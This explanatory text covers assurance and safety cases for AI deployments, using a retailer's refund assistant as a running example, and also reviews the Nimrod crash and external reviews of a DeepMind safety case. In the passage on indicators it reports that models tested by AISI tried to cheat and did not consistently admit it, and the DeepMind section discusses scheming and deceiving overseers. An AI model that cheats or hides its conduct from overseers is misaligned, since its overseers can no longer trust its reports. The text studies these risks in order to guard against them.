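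The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, how each will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a hypothetical plan for software that examines skin lesions might allow retraining on images from new cameras, but only if the software still finds at least 95% of melanomas in a test set that the developers have never seen. A change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

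The AI Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Under both systems, one assessment covers all the planned changes, so the company doesn't need a new one each time. The FDA makes that assessment itself, whereas under the AI Act most providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses assess their own systems.

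The retailer can use the same approach. In February, its finance director could approve a plan that lets engineers reword the assistant's greetings and explanations, as long as the refund rules in the prompt stay the same and the new version makes no more than 4 mistakes on 1,000 held-back requests. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If engineers try ten bad versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

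### Dynamic safety cases and their indicators

A traditional safety case is a document that people revise from time to time. In a dynamic safety case, software links the claims to current test results and operating data, so a bad result changes a claim's status as soon as it arrives. Lee and colleagues sketch tools for this. One builds the case and updates it after each round of design or testing, another checks it for gaps and inconsistencies, and a registry keeps the approved versions for auditors.

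Safety performance indicators often link claims to data. The term comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or has lost its support. An ordinary performance figure, such as the assistant's average reply time, could double without disproving any claim in the retailer's case.

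| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service refunds no more than $50 on any order | Refunds above $50 in the payment log | One |
| Staff catch wrongful refusals | Share of planted errors caught each month | Below the level that the authorisation relies on |
| New requests resemble the tested ones | Share of requests with attachments | Twice the share in the test set |

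An indicator that tracks an assumption can give a warning before the error rate rises. If the share of requests with attachments doubles, the February test no longer covers the work well, even if the assistant has made no mistakes so far. *Trustworthy AI series, part three*, from the British consultancy the Smith Institute, similarly recommends tracking changes in the data as well as in performance, with thresholds that trigger an investigation, retraining or suspension.

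Indicators cover only what someone measures. If the assistant wrongly refuses a customer, the customer may leave without anything appearing on the dashboard. Srivastava treats the absence of a signal from an unmonitored source of harm as an unresolved claim, not as evidence of safety. Indicators also should not rely on what the assistant reports about itself. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

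Software can switch off the payment tool when an indicator crosses its threshold, as with the automatic demotions in *The Digital Apprentice*, but a person should decide when to switch it back on. Srivastava's register of evidence is a more cautious design, since it only reports that a decision is due.

### Whether constant updating is affordable

Critics can reasonably object that nobody has the staff to keep such a case current. Suppose the retailer makes 52 prompt patches a year and receives 12 minor model updates and 2 major ones (the figures are invented). Grading 1,000 requests by hand after each of these 66 changes, at three minutes a request, would take 3,300 hours a year, or about two full-time employees.

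With Srivastava's table, the patches would need only a review. At an hour for each review and 50 hours for each of the 14 remaining tests, the total falls to about 750 hours. But the assistant decides only about 16,000 requests a year, which would take staff about 1,340 hours at five minutes each. Keeping this one piece of evidence current would take more than half of the time saved.

The larger European retailer is in a much better position. Its assistant decides 240,000 refunds a year, which would take staff 20,000 hours. Even if each of its tests were twice as large, upkeep would take less than 8% of that time. Test size depends on the threshold and hardly at all on the number of customers, so the relative burden is greatest for small deployments.

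A small retailer can cut the work by changing the system less often. If its contract lets it keep a fixed model version, it could combine the year's edits and updates into four releases and run a full test on each, which would take about 200 hours in total. A failure would be harder to trace to a particular edit, but the retailer would need to test edits separately only if a release failed. It could also use a script to grade old requests whose correct refund is already on record, so that repeating the test would take almost no work. It would still have to add new requests regularly, because engineers who see the same 1,000 every time will gradually fit the prompt to them.

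No one has measured what this upkeep costs in practice. Srivastava lists two open questions: whether teams can complete such records at an acceptable cost, and whether completing them changes any decisions. When a company can't afford all its planned checks, Srivastava recommends funding the most serious ones first, reserving some effort for random audits and giving management a list of the rest. Listing the unfunded checks is better than quietly rating them as less important, because the managers who set the budget then know which risks are going unchecked.

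## Reviewing an assurance case and finding its faults

An independent reviewer should look for faults in an assurance case before the risk owner signs. This is difficult when the case is long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much text may check its presentation instead of its reasoning.

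### The order of a review

A reviewer should first look for faults that would make the rest of the review pointless. If the retailer's test log comes from version 13 of the assistant, checking the statistics won't help anyone decide about version 14. The review could follow this order:

| Step | Question | Telltale sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| System | Is the tested system the one in use? | The test log names the model but not the prompt, tools or version |
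| Scope | Do the claim, the tests and the real use cover the same people and tasks? | The claim is about "customers", but everyone in the test wrote in English |
| Missing hazards | What could go wrong that the case leaves out? | Every hazard on the list comes with a reassuring result |
| Links | Why does each piece of evidence support its claim? | A test report sits directly under a claim, with no reasoning in between |
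| Safeguards | Who has shown that each safeguard works? | The case describes a safeguard but gives no catch rate |
| Triggers | What would reopen the decision? | The system has changed several times, but nobody has reassessed it |

The reviewer can't answer the first two questions from the document alone. They should compare it with the live settings and a sample of last week's conversations, which may include exchanges or business customers that the case doesn't cover.

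For hazards, the reviewer should write a list before reading the team's, because people find it hard to think beyond a list they have just read. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the team lists 15 hazards and the reviewer lists 12, with 9 on both lists. The reviewer has found 9 of the team's 15, or 60%. If the reviewer's 12 are also 60% of all the hazards, the total is

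12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

The two lists contain 18 different hazards, so about two are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because both lists tend to include the obvious hazards.

A reviewer can't check every link in a long case, so they could start with the claim that would do the most harm if it were false and trace it back to the raw log. Some faults show up in the arithmetic alone, such as the reported 2.8% of 200 tenders, which would be 5.6 tenders. If several claims rely on the same safeguard, as the refund claims rely on the payment limit, the reviewer should ask to see its test repeated. To check the triggers for reassessment, the reviewer can go through the software changes since the last authorisation and see whether each one led to the reassessment that the case promised.

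The reviewer should record each finding as a doubt about a particular claim and leave the deployment owner to answer it, because a reviewer who rewrites the case will later be reviewing their own work.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire soon after refuelling in the air and crashed near Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

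The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The dangerous layout of pipes and fuel tanks was decades old by then, and the safety case was the best opportunity to discover it. But Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. BAE finished its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make clear to the Ministry how much was unresolved. QinetiQ supported the case without properly checking BAE's work.

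A reviewer could have found this fault by counting the open hazards. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In the 1980s, engineers had added equipment for refuelling in the air, so the earlier flights were no evidence about its risks. A retailer would make the same mistake if it relied on a year of error-free refunds, mostly issued before the assistant got a new tool.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who run the system write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers who have revived the term, pointing out that the Ministry of Defence and others had already considered risk cases and rejected them. But the AI researchers suggest reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case, whereas the original idea was to replace it. The Ministry's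 rejection is therefore only weak evidence against the newer proposal.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they can nearly always find some. An engineer who has to show that the refund limit works may list the large refunds it blocked and not think to try store credit, as someone trying to break it might. Leveson therefore wants safety analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

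AI researchers have had a similar dispute. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes the same risk of motivated reasoning, but also quotes a reply from Joshua Clymer, who helped bring safety cases into AI. Clymer expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they help researchers think more clearly. For example, writing one made Clymer consider problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

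The other replies have someone argue against the system. An adversarial reviewer can look for faults in the finished case, a separate team can write a countercase, or the authors can record their own doubts as defeaters. These replies largely concede Leveson's point, since they rely on people doing what Leveson recommends. Recorded doubts are probably the weakest of the three, because authors can choose to record only doubts that are easy to answer.

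Adversarial reviewers are also biased. Someone whose job is to find faults will find some in any assurance case, so a long list of faults does not show that the system is unsafe. The risk owner needs to know which faults would change the decision. No study seems to have measured how much any of these remedies reduces bias.

The objection is also weaker for some claims than for others. When the retailer fixes a threshold and a test in advance, an optimistic team can't do much to change the result. The team has far more freedom when it chooses which hazards to list and argues that next month's requests will resemble last month's, so the reviewer should spend most of the time on those two parts.

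### What reviewers found in a Google DeepMind case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They praised the case for its unusually explicit argument, but found three gaps in its structure that matter for any deployment.

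The case did not define the deployed system. "The AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a single research team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls products such as Android and Chrome, and these uses carry very different risks.

The case also had no criticality rating, a rating of how serious a failure would be, which determines how rigorous the evidence has to be. The reviewers made their own, using three factors from the car industry: how severe the harm could be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it. They concluded that criticality was high. The case had not defined "severe harm", so they first had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

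Finally, the case did not say how long it would remain valid or what behaviour would invalidate it. This is a serious gap because the developer is deliberately improving some of the abilities that the case says the model lacks. For example, a model that understands its own situation is a better product, but it could also deceive its overseers more easily.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind used this case to make a deployment decision or only published it as research. The reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. The reviewers also used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create, and judged the value of their own review themselves. But anyone can check these three gaps by reading the case.

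The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. That is far too much effort for a $50 refund. But the reviewers found the most basic gaps very early, and they note that they could have sent the case back then if they had been in closer contact with the company. The retailer's reviewer could check in less than an hour whether a case has a system description, a consequence rating and an expiry date.

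### How AI developers borrowed the method

The gaps in that case fit a wider criticism of how AI developers use safety cases. Researchers who proposed safety cases for frontier AI justified them partly by their long use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers use the name without the methods.

Their main complaint is that frontier AI cases start too late. Most begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In the older industries, the case covers the system's whole life. The case for an aircraft engine, for example, rests on careful engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on the final tests.

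A case that starts this late can become "paper safety", the field's term for a document that approves a decision already made. To avoid this, Feakins and colleagues recommend starting from a risk assessment. For example, a developer worried that a model could help someone build a weapon would first ask how the model acquired the knowledge. The developer could then train the model to refuse such requests, add further protection because that training is imperfect, and name a person to accept the remaining risk. The safety case would explain each decision.

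Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the proposals they criticise do discuss development, though briefly. They also expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. They illustrate their approach with two hazards but give no evidence that it leads to safer models. The Nimrod's safety case failed even though it came from a mature industry with established methods.

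The retailer can't follow this advice in full because it did not train the model, but it did choose the vendor, write the prompt and decide which tools the assistant would have. If it records its reasons as it makes these decisions, a later reviewer can see why the refund limit is in the payment service and what might go wrong if someone moved it.

### Whether assurance cases improve safety

No published study seems to have compared accident rates with and without assurance cases. Industries that require them also have inspectors, incident reporting and trained engineers, so a good safety record could come from any of these.

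AI evaluation methods have a similar problem. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cite a review in which about two thirds of the tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they work. To test their own method properly, they would want a randomised study that follows organisations over several years and checks whether AI systems improve more with the method than without it.

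Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of AI deployments have a serious incident each year, and an assurance case would reduce that to 5% (the figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 deployments in each group. If the rate instead fell from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 in each group.

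A smaller experiment could test whether assurance cases improve decisions. Researchers could ask risk owners to judge the same deployments, half of which have a serious hidden fault. Some risk owners would get an assurance case for each deployment, and others an ordinary test report. If the cases help, the people who read them should reject more of the faulty deployments without rejecting more of the sound ones.

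### Language models as reviewers

Language models could make reviews much cheaper. Yu and colleagues used four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review four human-written assurance cases. Two were for cars, one was for a pump that delivers pain medication, and one was for messaging software. The models assessed whether each argument was understandable, correctly laid out, complete enough to assess, and open to challenge. The researchers used three prompt styles and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

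The models agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on the models' scores with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The 12 values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and 9 were negative. Kappa somewhat exaggerates the disagreement here, because it treats scores of 3 and 4 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5, and most average scores were between 2.5 and 3.75. Still, a retailer that asked one of these models to score its case would have learned little about how another would score it.

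An expert then rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The models' overall averages ranged from 2.92 to 3.59 with a bare request and improved to between 1.95 and 2.53 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

The reviews that challenged the argument matter most for finding faults. With the best instructions, the expert's ratings of these reviews were 1.1 to 1.3 for explanation but 3.0 to 3.55 for usefulness, where lower is better. A busy risk owner could easily mistake a detailed criticism for an important one.

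The models missed real faults and reported false ones. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the medication pump's case had no evidence for the claim that the pump prevented overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported this too, but also wrongly reported that a second claim had no support, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models sometimes missed unfinished claims. Models may be especially weak at finding omissions, as they were in Litvak's test of AI peer review.

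These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Current ones are far stronger and would probably write better reviews. The study was also small, and one of its co-authors rated all the reviews without an agreed answer key. The retailer can test a current model by removing a hazard, an assumption and a piece of evidence from an old case and checking which of these omissions the model's review identifies.

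Researchers also use models to draft assurance cases and defeaters. The field still lacks common standards for evaluating such work, and Yu and colleagues cite a call for them. Drafting seems riskier than reviewing, because a model can write a fluent argument for a claim even when the evidence doesn't support it. If the retailer uses a model to draft its case, a person should check every link, and the same model should not review the result.

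### Outside reviewers

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for outside reviewers to assess an AI system. The reviewer interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, collects data and documents, and grades the organisation's practices and results on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The reviewer then writes a report with an overall grade and recommended improvements.

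They tried it on two systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people about an already retired tool for labelling business documents. One said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, and learned that a user could not find out how the tool's decisions affected applicants. Both findings concern a system's purpose, and an accuracy test could miss them.

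This is early evidence. Members of the research team ran both trials and did not examine the systems' data or measured performance. Six outside experts thought the process would be useful, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation. The process also grades how well an organisation works, so a good grade, like a certificate, doesn't show that a particular claim is true.

Companies may not volunteer for such a review. One of the experts could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, partly because internal teams know the business better. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a review while the company is still deciding what to build, because faults are cheaper to fix then.

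### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British government has tried to make outside reviews more common and more reliable. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. It estimated that the market contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could contribute over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI came down. Independent reviewers made up only a small part of the market.

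The roadmap promised a consortium to develop the profession, a description of the skills reviewers need, work on reviewers' access to information, and an £11 million innovation fund. The consortium began work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks, which include a voluntary code of ethics. Certification may follow, probably starting with AI auditors. For now, no professional body sets standards for reviewers, so the retailer has to judge an outside reviewer's competence itself.

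In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department that had published the roadmap. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to the business department. It is unclear which of the two is now responsible for the roadmap.

The work has continued, though parts of it are late. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* gave spring 2026 as the date for the first applications to the innovation fund. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for an event on 28 September, describes the fund as only just opening. The code of ethics, the skills framework and the work on access to information were still in progress. The last may matter most to the retailer, because an outside reviewer can't check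 the vendor's part of the case unless the vendor cooperates.

### Who pays the reviewer

The organisation under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Research on assurance has commercial ties too. PwC sponsors the centre that helped fund the work by Kim and colleagues, and the accounting firm could profit if companies bought more outside reviews. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the trials.

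There seems to be no study of how payment affects reviews of AI systems. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

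The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not have been the main cause. Rechecking an emissions reading is also easier than rechecking an argument. And a reviewer can fail even when the company under review isn't paying it. QinetiQ was advising the Ministry of Defence, not BAE, when it failed to check the Nimrod case properly.

The retailer can copy parts of this arrangement. The finance director, who has to accept the risk, could choose the reviewer and pay a fixed fee from a budget that the head of customer support doesn't control. A second reviewer could recheck a few randomly chosen claims, and the first reviewer should know this in advance.
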